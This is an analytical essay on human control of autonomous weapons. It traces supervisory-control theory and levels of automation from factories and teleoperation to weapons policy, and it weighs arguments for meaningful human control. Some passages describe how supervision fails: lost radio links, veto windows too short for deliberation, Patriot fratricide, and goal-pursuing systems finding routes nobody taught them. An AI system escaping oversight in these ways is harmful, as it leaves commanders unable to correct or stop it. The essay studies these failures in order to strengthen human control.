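# Human control of autonomous weapons: the supervised-tool model, its limits with advanced systems, and the alternatives

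## What autonomous weapons are and where people take part in an attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross use similar definitions. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines it as a weapon in which sensor processing, rather than human input, triggers the attack. There was no internationally agreed definition when Scharre and Horowitz surveyed the field in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015).

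Since 1980, US warships have carried a gun that can fire on incoming missiles by itself. Scharre and Horowitz, two American defence analysts, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defensive systems that can also fire by themselves. Weapons that fly out and search for targets were much rarer in 2015. The two analysts found only one in service, an Israeli munition called Harpy. A later essay from the Hoover Institution describes a growing number of systems that can work autonomously and could target people, which Harpy's sensors cannot do directly.

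States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. They gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and left its legal form open, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Hardly anyone in this debate argues that a machine should be held responsible for an attack. The disagreement is over what a person has to do, and when, for the attack to remain under human control. It is hard to follow without knowing how an attack is carried out.

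### One attack, step by step

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on, say, a mobile radar behind enemy lines into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call this sequence the kill chain.

Finding the radar means detecting something that might be worth attacking. Fixing it means pointing more sensors at it until analysts know what it is and exactly where it is. Tracking means following it if it moves, and if the sensors lose it, the staff may have to go back a step or start again. Most of the legal and military judgments are made in the fourth step, called "target". Staff in an operations centre choose a weapon, estimate the damage to whatever is nearby, check the attack against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and get approval from whoever holds the authority. All this can make it the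 longest step. In the fifth step, "engage", somebody confirms that the target is hostile and sends an order, which the weapon's operator has to receive and understand. In the last step, the staff use sensors to check the result and may recommend a second attack.

If the target may soon vanish, all this may have to happen within minutes. The work is slower for a fixed target. Detailed planning usually starts 72 hours before the day's missions begin, and the pilot who drops the bomb may have had no part in choosing what it hits. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes how lawyers, staff officers and commanders have already made that choice. So even an attack with very little automation has no single moment at which "the human" decides, because several people each decide a part.

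Machines already do many of the other tasks in an attack. Scharre and Horowitz list the ones that militaries automate: detecting, identifying, tracking and ranking possible targets, drawing an operator's attention to them, aiming, timing the shot, steering the munition and setting off the warhead. The Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, automatically detects and tracks drones and aims firearms at them. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees it, even as a picture. A computer identifies the aircraft, mostly from radar, and the pilot weighs that identification against the aircraft's height, speed and identification signals. After launch, the missile steers itself. Self-steering munitions date back to the Second World War, when Germany's Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then turned towards the noise of a ship's propeller.

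None of this makes a weapon autonomous by the usual definition, which depends on whether a person chooses the specific target. Here, a person has still picked out the ship or aircraft.

### A drone, an air-defence battery and Harpy

A remotely piloted drone is the least automated of the three. If its own camera spots the radar, finding and fixing become almost a single step, and Air Force doctrine then allows the target and engage steps to proceed without a lengthy approval process. The steps take less time, but people still carry them out, and a person controls every use of the drone's weapons.

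Missiles or rockets can arrive faster than anyone could approve each shot, so air-defence batteries such as the American Patriot have a mode in which the machine completes the engagement. People decide beforehand what counts as a threat and which threats to fire on. Once an operator switches the mode on, the system detects whatever is coming in, compares it with these criteria and fires. The Phalanx, the ship-borne gun mentioned above, works in much the same way. An operator normally controls it directly and turns to the automatic mode when there are more threats than a person can follow (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). In these cases, the operator approves the change of mode rather than each shot.

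The crew can also see what the system is shooting at and stop it. Because they are on the same ship or base as the system, they can disable the hardware by hand if the software fails. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew may be too late to prevent a wrong shot, though they can prevent further ones.

Harpy's operators launch it towards an area without choosing a particular radar. It flies a search pattern, and when it detects a radar signal that fits its criteria, it dives into the source. No operator approves the individual strike or can call it off. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the manufacturer's brochure, advertises a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys enemy radars.

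Harpy may not need a cleverer computer than an ordinary homing missile. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless somebody aims it at a known radar. Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. Its sensors may be as simple as the HARM's, but it has enough time and space to search for a target, so a person no longer chooses the target.

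A single product can also allow either human-controlled or autonomous attacks. IAI sells a 50-kilogram weapon for use against air defences that offers either "man in the loop" or fully autonomous operation.

### In, on and out of the loop

"Loop" is the usual shorthand for these differences. It comes from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle in which a system senses, acts and senses again. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a 1965 review for NASA, the US space agency, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Weapons policy now has three terms. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a watching person stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the individual attack after activation. The drone, the battery in automatic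 mode and Harpy are the standard examples, in that order. (Engineers also grade machines on finer scales, called levels of automation.)

Terms such as "out of the loop" describe a person's relation to a machine, not how sophisticated the machine is. A landmine, for example, is a simple device, but the human is out of the loop.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban, used the same three categories but counted a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if that person's supervision was too weak to make a real difference. By that standard, how an air-defence battery is classified depends on how many seconds its crew has to intervene.

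A more serious problem is that people disagree about which steps the loop includes. An essay in the magazine Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The same missile has a human in the loop if the loop includes the pilot's decision to release it, but not if the loop covers only what the missile does with its own radar.

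DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes the same point about a car with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop for driving and on the loop for keeping distance. The person's role is harder to classify with the uncrewed "wingman" aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, said in 2022 that the pilot would be "calling plays", like a football coach. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop, which could include this pilot.

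Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on these weapons, adds that officials confuse the tactical loop, in which a person decides on each shot, with the operational loop, in which a commander authorises the mission. A commander always authorises the mission, so if that were enough, even Harpy would have a human in the loop and the phrase would not exclude any weapon. He would replace the loop terms with "human judgment", the term the directive uses.

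That may be more than the problem requires. Most of the ambiguity goes away if "the loop" always means the attack on a specific target. The AMRAAM's pilot is then in the loop, having picked the aircraft, and Harpy's operators are out of it. But this definition doesn't measure the quality of a person's control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a person in a closed room who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on. That person is in the loop by any definition but controls nothing that matters. Cases like this motivate the demand for "meaningful" human control.

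### What the law asks, and of whom

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who attacks. Distinction means telling combatants from civilians and attacking only combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are practical steps to limit civilian casualties, such as checking the target or choosing another time to attack.

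These duties fall on people because only people can obey or break them. Horowitz and Scharre argue that someone who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon has used it as a tool and remains responsible for the crime.

The timing of the judgment varies widely among the three weapons. A drone's crew can assess whether a particular radar has civilians beside it at the time of the attack. Whoever launches Harpy has to make that judgment in advance for every radar that might transmit in the search area over the next few hours. That may be manageable for radars in a war zone, which are military objects with a recognisable signal. It is much harder when the targets are people because, as Human Rights Watch argued, telling a frightened civilian from an attacker means understanding what the person intends.

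### What makes a system advanced

The Harpy and the Phalanx follow rules written by people. Newer weapons differ from them in four ways, any one of which makes a system "advanced".

The first is learned behaviour. A computer-vision program that recognises tanks learns its criteria from examples, and nobody can tell from its code exactly what it will identify as a tank. Horowitz imagines a next-generation missile whose seeker uses such a program. If it were fired where communications are jammed, nobody could overrule it after launch.

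Supervision is also harder when drones work as a group. One operator can watch one drone, but a group whose members share information and divide up the work gives that operator far more to follow, and some of the important interactions are between the drones themselves.

Advanced weapons can also operate for long periods without contact with their operators. Horowitz points to the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted aircraft, and to American planning for a Pacific war without reliable communications. Both give militaries a reason to want weapons that keep operating without a link. Harpy already does this with simple rules, so a weapon can be "advanced" in this sense without being "sophisticated."

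The last is the pursuit of a goal through many steps, where the person sets an aim and the system works out how to reach it. Of the four, this is the least developed in weapons. Horowitz describes a later generation of wingman aircraft that would take an order to attack enemy bombers, find the bombers and launch their own missiles. But in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said that the large language models behind today's software agents were poorly suited to powering autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon was not using them for that purpose.

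Some autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx, are not advanced, and an advanced missile with a seeker trained by machine learning is not autonomous if it flies only at the ship an officer chose.

The rules under discussion mostly don't reflect these differences. According to Jurist's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the chair of the CCW's expert group proposed in April 2026 that states make sure they can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, keep it within a defined perimeter, prevent it from significantly changing its own mission and deactivate it in time. A Phalanx crew can do all of that because they stand next to the gun, know what it fires at and can switch it off. It is much less clear who could do any of it for forty aircraft that learned to recognise their targets and lost their radio link an hour ago. That leaves open whether supervision designed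 for simpler machines still gives people control over weapons like these.

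## Human supervision in factories and how it became a model for weapons

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a person plans, instructs, monitors and corrects a machine that does the task itself, as a factory worker does with a robot. Researchers developed most of the theory between about 1950 and 2000, and the weapons debate took much of its vocabulary from them, including graded scales of autonomy and the operator's veto. Supervisory control works best in factories, but most of the theory began with research on air traffic and on controlling machines on the Moon and the seabed.

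### Dividing the work

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues published a report on air navigation and traffic control that became famous for a list of eleven statements comparing people with machines. Six cover things people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. The other five cover the strengths of machines: responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and erasing it, calculating and reasoning from rules, and doing many things at once.

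The list suggests a simple way to design a system, which engineers call function allocation. Each task goes to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, place this method in a tradition dating from the Industrial Revolution, when the aim was to replace people wherever a machine could do a dull or dangerous job better, faster or more cheaply.

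*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) points out that researchers were still citing the list sixty years later. Parts of it are out of date. It puts perceiving patterns on the human side, but a computer-vision program that recognises tanks also perceives patterns. The entry for judgment has lasted better, and much of the case for keeping a person involved in an attack still depends on it.

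Bradshaw and colleagues object to the whole idea of handing over tasks one by one. When designers automate part of a job, they also change the parts that remain, because the person now depends on the machine and has to coordinate with it. Someone who used to search a radar screen for aircraft and now checks a computer's findings has a different job, and not necessarily an easier one. (Lisanne Bainbridge made a related point about industrial plants in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".)

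### From remote hands to supervised machines

Supervisory control began as a solution to a problem with remote-controlled arms. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan dates the first modern remote-controlled arms to about 1945. Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, developed mechanical arms that copied an operator's movements, so that people could handle radioactive material from outside a sealed room. Motors soon replaced the cables that linked the operator's controls to the arms, and closed-circuit television then allowed the operator to be any distance away.

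But a radio signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon and as long to return, so an operator on Earth had to move the arm a little, wait to see what had happened, and move it again. This problem arose on a real mission with Surveyor, an early American lunar lander. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan described a way to work around the delay by putting a computer at the far end and sending it short instructions. The machine could then react immediately to whatever it touched, and the operator only had to tell it what to do next.

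Factory robots were developing at about the same time. By 1970 Unimation, General Electric and other manufacturers had begun using simple ones, mostly for spot welding and paint spraying. By 1980 workers could do simple programming from the shop floor with a push-button box called a teach pendant.

Sheridan explains the term "supervisory control" by analogy with a human supervisor who directs and monitors a human subordinate. The supervisor gives the machine goals, constraints, plans and orders. The machine reports its progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data on request. Between these exchanges, it repeatedly senses and acts on its own, so one person can supervise several machines.

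This relation contains what can be called the tool model, in which the machine is subordinate to its user, carries out the user's purpose and has none of its own. The analogy with a human subordinate is loose, since human subordinates have their own purposes and sometimes question an order because of them.

An experimental robotic arm at MIT in the late 1970s shows how supervision works in practice. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut, pressed a button to record the position and entered a short program to grip the nut with a set force, turn it 180 degrees and pull. If the arm met more than a certain resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, went back and turned again until the nut came free. The operator could save the program for later, and could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing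 a stop button.

Sheridan later divided a supervisor's work into five tasks, and the operator of this arm does all of them. The operator plans (works out the movements and what will count as success), teaches (records the position and enters the program), monitors the arm, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the result how to plan better next time. In this scheme the machine does not learn, and it does the same thing each time unless somebody changes its program.

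### The ten levels

The best-known product of this research is a scale from full human operation to full machine operation. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles, and especially their arms and sensors, from a distance. In the form that later researchers mostly use, it has these levels of automation:

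1. The person does everything without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
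9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The loop terms fit this scale fairly easily, with the person in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upwards.

The 1978 wording of level 6 had the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas later versions, including the one above, allow only a limited time. The difference matters little to somebody unscrewing a nut on the seabed, but a great deal to a crew facing incoming missiles.

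### One example, graded twice

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed grading a machine's automation separately for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. They did this because a machine may perform some functions alone and leave others to a person, which a single number can't describe.

A weapon's autonomy also needs to be described function by function. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, give the example of a Samsung sentry gun that finds targets by itself with motion detectors but does not move, navigate or fire by itself. With many guided munitions, by contrast, a person chooses the target and the munition does the rest.

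In a robot welding cell in a car factory, a conveyor brings in a car body, clamps hold it, and the robot makes a stored series of spot welds. A supervisor watches a panel outside the fence and has a stop button. In an air-defence battery, radar detects an approaching object, software classifies it as a missile, and the battery fires an interceptor unless the operator vetoes the shot within a few seconds.

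| Function | Welding cell | Air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors register whether the body is in place and how much current is flowing (level 7) | Radar searches the sky and follows what it finds (level 7) |
| Analysing it | The controller compares the readings with fixed limits (level 7) | Software works out from speed, height, course and identification signals what each object is (level 7) |
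| Deciding | If the readings are within limits, the controller starts the next stored weld (level 7) | Software picks a target and prepares to fire, and the operator can veto (level 6) |
| Carrying it out | The robot welds, and the supervisor can stop it (level 7) | The battery launches and guides the interceptor (level 7) |

These grades are debatable because the scale doesn't account for decisions people made in advance, which make up much of the control over both machines. An engineer chose every weld while teaching the robot, so one could argue that the robot decides nothing and put the cell at level 1 for deciding. People also chose the battery's criteria in advance.

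Oddly, the two columns are nearly identical, and where they differ, the battery's operator has more say than the factory's supervisor. Yet hardly anyone would think the battery was under firmer human control. Unlike the operator, the supervisor can look away for a minute without much risk. This difference comes from the surroundings of the two machines, which the grades don't reflect.

### What the factory model assumes

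The welding cell is easy to supervise because its owners have arranged its surroundings to suit it. This kind of supervision depends on nine conditions, most of which factory staff don't need to think about.

1. The workplace is closed and engineered. A fence keeps people out of the cell, and everything inside is there because an engineer put it there. The battery watches a sky that airliners and friendly aircraft also use.
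2. The task is fixed. The robot makes the same welds until somebody reprograms it. "Shoot down incoming missiles" sounds just as fixed, but next week's missiles may fly differently. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that software can do splendidly in the circumstances its designers had in mind and fail badly when the context changes.
3. The machine has no purposes of its own. The robot repeats stored movements and won't look for some other way to get the car welded. The same is true of the battery, which applies criteria that people wrote.
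4. Faults are visible. An inspector can find a missing weld by looking or measuring. If the software has mistaken an airliner for a missile, the operator's screen shows a missile.
5. There is time to react. A bad weld can wait until the end of the line. The battery's operator has only the time before the interceptor must leave if it is to meet the missile.
6. The link works. A wire runs from the stop button to the robot. The battery's crew is also close by, whereas Harpy's operators cannot call off a strike.
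7. There is a safe state, meaning a condition in which a failing machine harms nobody. For the robot, this is simply standing still. A battery that stands still does no damage itself but lets the missile through.
8. Stoppages are cheap. A false alarm costs the factory a few minutes of production, so the supervisor can press the button on a mere suspicion. An operator who vetoes a shot on a mere suspicion may lose the base.
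9. There is no opponent. Nobody dresses up a car body to fool the welding robot. An attacker may send decoys, jam the radar or launch more missiles at once than the crew can follow.

The battery clearly meets only two of these conditions: it has no purposes of its own, and its link works. Its crew compensates for some of the others by using the automatic mode sparingly. Advanced weapons can fail to meet even those two. A drone that flies for hours through jamming has no link, and a system that pursues a goal through many steps may find a way to reach it that nobody taught it.

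The engineers' theory does not depend on all nine conditions. Sheridan wanted a person involved because many tasks in space are too unpredictable to automate fully, and supervisory control was designed for slow communication links. Some industries don't meet all the conditions either. A chemical plant in the middle of a reaction may have no simple safe state, and shutting it down can be expensive. But a machine on the Moon can usually stop and wait for instructions, and nobody there is trying to deceive it. The absence of an opponent is the condition that laboratories, factories and space missions nearly always meet and weapons hardly ever do.

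### How the scale reached weapons policy

The military was interested in this research early. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work at MIT on supervisory control under water, according to a report by the US Navy's Naval Ocean Systems Center on an arm for an unmanned submersible. The Navy wanted machines that could do useful work at depth. The same ideas later spread to the planning of military vehicles in general.

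A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the armed services had made numerous attempts to turn ideas about autonomy from the 1970s into development plans. Most of these plans seemed to rely on popularised versions of Sheridan's levels. Planners treated the levels of autonomy as stages that a vehicle would reach one after another.

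Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, brought the scale into the debate about limits on weapons. He wrote for the states that were discussing "meaningful human control" under the CCW, and told them that engineers already had a large literature on the subject. His chapter *Staying in the loop* (2016) replaces the division into autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with levels of supervisory control. The purpose was to make it clearer who commands what and who is responsible. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, uses five levels, which correspond roughly to the ten like this:

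| Sharkey's level | Who does what | Closest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 |
| 2 | A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | 4 and 5 |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | 6 |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a person | 7 to 10 |

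Sharkey's scale combines Sheridan and Verplank's top four levels into one. Those levels differ mainly in what the computer tells the person after it acts, which is useful if a robot arm has dropped a nut but too late to save anyone at the target of an attack. Sharkey's scale also covers only the choice of target, while the ten levels could apply to any part of a job.

His first level is more than a division of labour. It requires the commander or operator to know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, to notice changes since the planning stage, to have enough time to deliberate, and to have a quick way of calling the attack off. These requirements resemble several of the conditions that a factory provides automatically: time, a working link and a way to stop. Sharkey had to write them in because a battlefield doesn't provide them. (He accepts the first level, accepts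 the second under conditions and rejects the rest.)

The idea of the machine as a subordinate tool came with the vocabulary. Sheridan himself describes the machine as the subordinate. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the hope that machines will simply take over human tasks came from industry and also appears in military programmes, such as a US Navy effort to run large ships with smaller crews.

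Firlej and Taeihagh explain that the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control" because US officials found it misleading and too restrictive. The word could imply that autonomous weapons were "mere tools dependent on constant human input". A US delegation told the CCW's expert group that a person may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment, and gave an example much like the button-presser in the closed room.

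So the officials considered the tool model and rejected one part of it, constant input from the operator. Under the directive, the weapon is still supposed to do what its operator intends, and if it can't complete an attack in line with those intentions, it should break off or ask the operator for further input. This is very close to how a welding cell stops and calls the supervisor when a reading is out of range. Firlej and Taeihagh call the directive's provision a classic case of direct control, in a policy that otherwise relies mostly on design and testing.

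### The engineers' doubts about levels

Many engineers already wanted to drop the scale by the time people debating autonomous weapons adopted it. The Defense Science Board's task force reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy", called them "counter-productive" and recommended that the Pentagon abandon the concept.

The task force's main complaint was that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. A drone may also be at several levels at once, navigating by itself while a person studies its video and decides what to do next. The mixture changes between take-off, search and landing, but levels suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. The task force thought that planning by levels had produced brittle designs, which worked in the expected situation but left the services to add people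 when something else happened.

As a replacement, it proposed three sets of questions for designers. The first covers which decisions belong to the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, and which of them a computer should take or share. The second covers how that division changes during the mission. The third covers what the whole system loses when one part of it becomes more automatic. For instance, a planning program that saves computing time by assuming the situation will stay as expected may be slow to detect that its plan no longer applies.

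The task force wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy, and one of its objections to levels of autonomy was that they fed commanders' fears of machines getting out of control. It assured commanders that people supervise every system to some degree, and that there are no fully autonomous machines, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. This is true only if "supervision" is defined broadly enough to include Harpy, whose operators choose the search area and then can do nothing more. Such a broad definition doesn't help much in deciding which weapons are under control.

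A year later, Bradshaw and colleagues took up the board's criticism and gave seven further reasons to doubt the levels. Some mainly interest designers, such as the complaint that levels don't help in writing software. Others bear directly on weapons, such as the objection that the levels aren't always in order, since it can be unclear which of two arrangements is more autonomous. Sharkey's scale has this problem too. An operator who gets a ranked list of targets is at the second level, but Sharkey warns that people tend to accept whatever is at the top. An operator who does that is in practice approving a single suggestion, which is the third level.

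Another objection is that "autonomy" mixes up two things that Bradshaw and colleagues separate: self-sufficiency, or how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A mistake would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. A machine can also be given more freedom than its abilities justify. A landmine is an extreme case, with complete freedom to act and almost no ability to tell what it is acting on. A single scale would rate it as highly autonomous, alongside far more capable machines.

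The levels may also fail to predict how well people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation in complex industrial processes, report that models of this kind have been of little use for such predictions there. Their evidence deserves some weight in the weapons debate because an air-defence crew's work is more like running a complicated process from displays than minding a welding robot.

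The usual defence of the scale is that it was meant only to describe. The Defense Science Board itself says that Sheridan had provided a vocabulary for how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and that others turned it into a set of milestones. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and later said that they were never a prescription for designing automation.

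Scales of automation levels are still in common use, and some engineers now use them more carefully. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) starts from the car industry's six levels, which run from no automation to full automation, and turns each into a specific set of actions that the car's automation may take. The level alone doesn't establish whether the arrangement is safe, so the method then computes whether the automation can keep the car safe with those actions, whatever a simulated driver does.

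The defence is less help to anyone who wants to base a law on levels, because a law does prescribe. Sharkey's version does not assume that a machine stays at one level. It grades how the target is chosen in a particular attack, so the same weapon can be at different levels in different attacks. A rule against attacks at level 4 would therefore make sense even if the term "a level 4 weapon" did not. But the level still leaves out most of what made the welding cell easy to supervise. For example, a battery could be at level 4 whether its crew had four seconds or four minutes to veto a shot.

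## The case for a human decision on every attack

Some critics of autonomous weapons want to close this gap by regulating the supervisor's role. They would apply the supervised-tool model to advanced weapons only if a person truly decides on each attack or can refuse it. They call this "meaningful human control", a phrase that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits to the British campaign group Article 36.

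### A reply to a British promise

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine had described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. But the doctrine also said that letting the aircraft fire on the evidence of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the system could properly assess the legal principles.

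In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 asked the UK government to explain what it meant by human control. People set the limits of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of human control rules out nothing if that is all it means. Article 36 wanted human control over each attack. The people planning an attack would need to know what is in the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there. An operator would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

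An individual attack, in this sense, can include several targets. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for CCW delegates, gives the example of an existing artillery shell that selects its own target. A commander sets the search area shortly before firing, and the shell strikes the first object whose heat resembles that of a combat vehicle's engine, even if that object is a school bus. But if the area is small and the time short, the commander can find out what else is there and apply the law. Article 36 worried that militaries would treat better sensors as a reason to allow larger areas and longer times.

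The fullest statement of the idea came three years later, from the political scientist Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control at all. The other is that the button-presser in the closed room, who fires on a computer's cue, isn't exercising control in any substantive sense. (An early version of the example appears in the 2013 memo.)

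Few people in the debate would dispute either premise, but together they rule out only the extremes. For the cases in between, Roff and Moyes list what increases human control over any technology: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the technology and the surroundings; timely action by a person; the ability of someone or something to intervene in time; and people's accountability for the result.

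They keep the tool model on purpose because, they argue, many of the puzzles about accountability arise when people treat weapons as agents. If the weapon is a tool, the existing rules on commanders' responsibility can apply to whoever uses it.

### Why a chance to veto is not enough

Sharkey objects to a short veto on psychological grounds. People reason both quickly and automatically and slowly and deliberately, and stress or hurry disrupts the slow reasoning. Fast reasoning is good enough for riding a bicycle, but people who rely on it suppress doubt, invent intentions and ignore missing evidence. Sharkey imagines an observer who sees people loading rakes onto a truck and mistakes them for rifles. Another observer mistakes a man firing a rifle for a fighter because he doesn't look around and see the wolf that is after the man's goats.

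At level 4 of Sharkey's scale, the program attacks unless a person vetoes it within a limited time, so the operator may have time only for fast reasoning. Sharkey blames the demands of a fast veto for the Patriot battery's errors in the Iraq war, when it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

He also has a legal objection, which I find more persuasive because it doesn't depend on how well a particular crew performs. The law of war presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. Under a veto system the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, so an operator who hesitates because they are unsure has in effect allowed it. At Level 5 the program attacks without human involvement, so there is no chance to object.

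Sharkey also rejects level 3, where a person must approve the program's target before an attack. He cites an experiment in which operators who approved a computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong. Article 36's 2013 demand for information about why an object "has been suggested" assumes, by contrast, that approving a machine's suggestion can be acceptable. Article 36's position seems stronger. Sharkey accepts a list of targets at level 2 if the operator has time to deliberate, and it is hard to see why an operator with an hour and independent sources couldn't deliberate equally well about a single suggestion.

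The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed making Sharkey's conditions for level 1 a rule for all attacks. ICRAC (2019) told CCW delegates that for "each and every attack", a commander or operator should know the target area, have time to deliberate and be able to abort quickly.

Peter Asaro, who read the statement, added that states wanting genuine control would by definition not be using autonomous weapons. The rule does amount to a ban on autonomous weapons, but it still allows other advanced weapons. A drone that has learned to recognise tanks could still find one and wait for a human to decide whether to attack. If the drone lost its radio link, it could keep searching but not attack.

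Taken literally, the rule also prohibits the Phalanx's automatic mode, even though hardly anyone objects to shooting down missiles. An exception for targets with nobody in them would remove most of this difficulty, but the people the Patriot killed were in aircraft that the battery should have recognised as friendly.

### From a legal duty to the moment of attack

The best argument for the rule is a legal one. It goes like this:

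1. The duties in the law of war fall on people. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
2. Meeting these duties takes judgment case by case. A building may be a military objective today and a civilian one tomorrow, and no formula gives the point at which expected civilian harm becomes excessive.
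3. A machine cannot take over this judgment. It has no legal duties, and it only compares what its sensors detect with indicators that stand in for a lawful target.
4. A person therefore has to judge each attack.
5. Because circumstances change, the person has to do so at the time of the attack.

The first two steps are fairly secure. Article 36 (2014) considered human control an expectation already implicit in the law and asked states to make it an explicit requirement. Roff and Moyes infer from the Protocol that its drafters meant people to use their judgment on each attack. They add that an order from a senior commander far removed from the fighting doesn't meet this requirement, and that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a new human order.

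Step 3 is more open to dispute. In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020) argues that with machine learning, human control may become unnecessary for obeying the law or even make it harder to obey. If a trained system mistook buses for tanks less often than soldiers did, requiring a soldier's decision could lead to more civilian deaths.

Article 36 argued in 2013 that rules such as proportionality require moral judgment, and that they have force because people who could break them choose to comply. This is a good reason to keep a person responsible for deciding how much civilian harm is acceptable, but a much weaker reason to have a person decide whether a warm object is a tank or a bus. That is a question of fact, so whichever is more accurate, the person or the machine, should answer it.

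Step 5 needs further argument to follow from step 4. Air forces plan many attacks days ahead, and nobody thinks a cruise missile is unlawful because its crew judged the target before launch rather than at impact. But in those attacks someone has checked a particular building, whereas whoever launches Harpy has chosen only a category of target, enemy radars, and an area to search.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) treats this difference as important. The Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military ones. Sari, a professor of international law, reads this as a duty to verify the specific person or object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not help an attacker tell whether a sensor has detected a launcher or a lorry. Military manuals and court decisions support this reading. Norway's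 manual refers to locating "the right person", and in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges refused to accept that the character of the zones where attacks took place made those attacks lawful.

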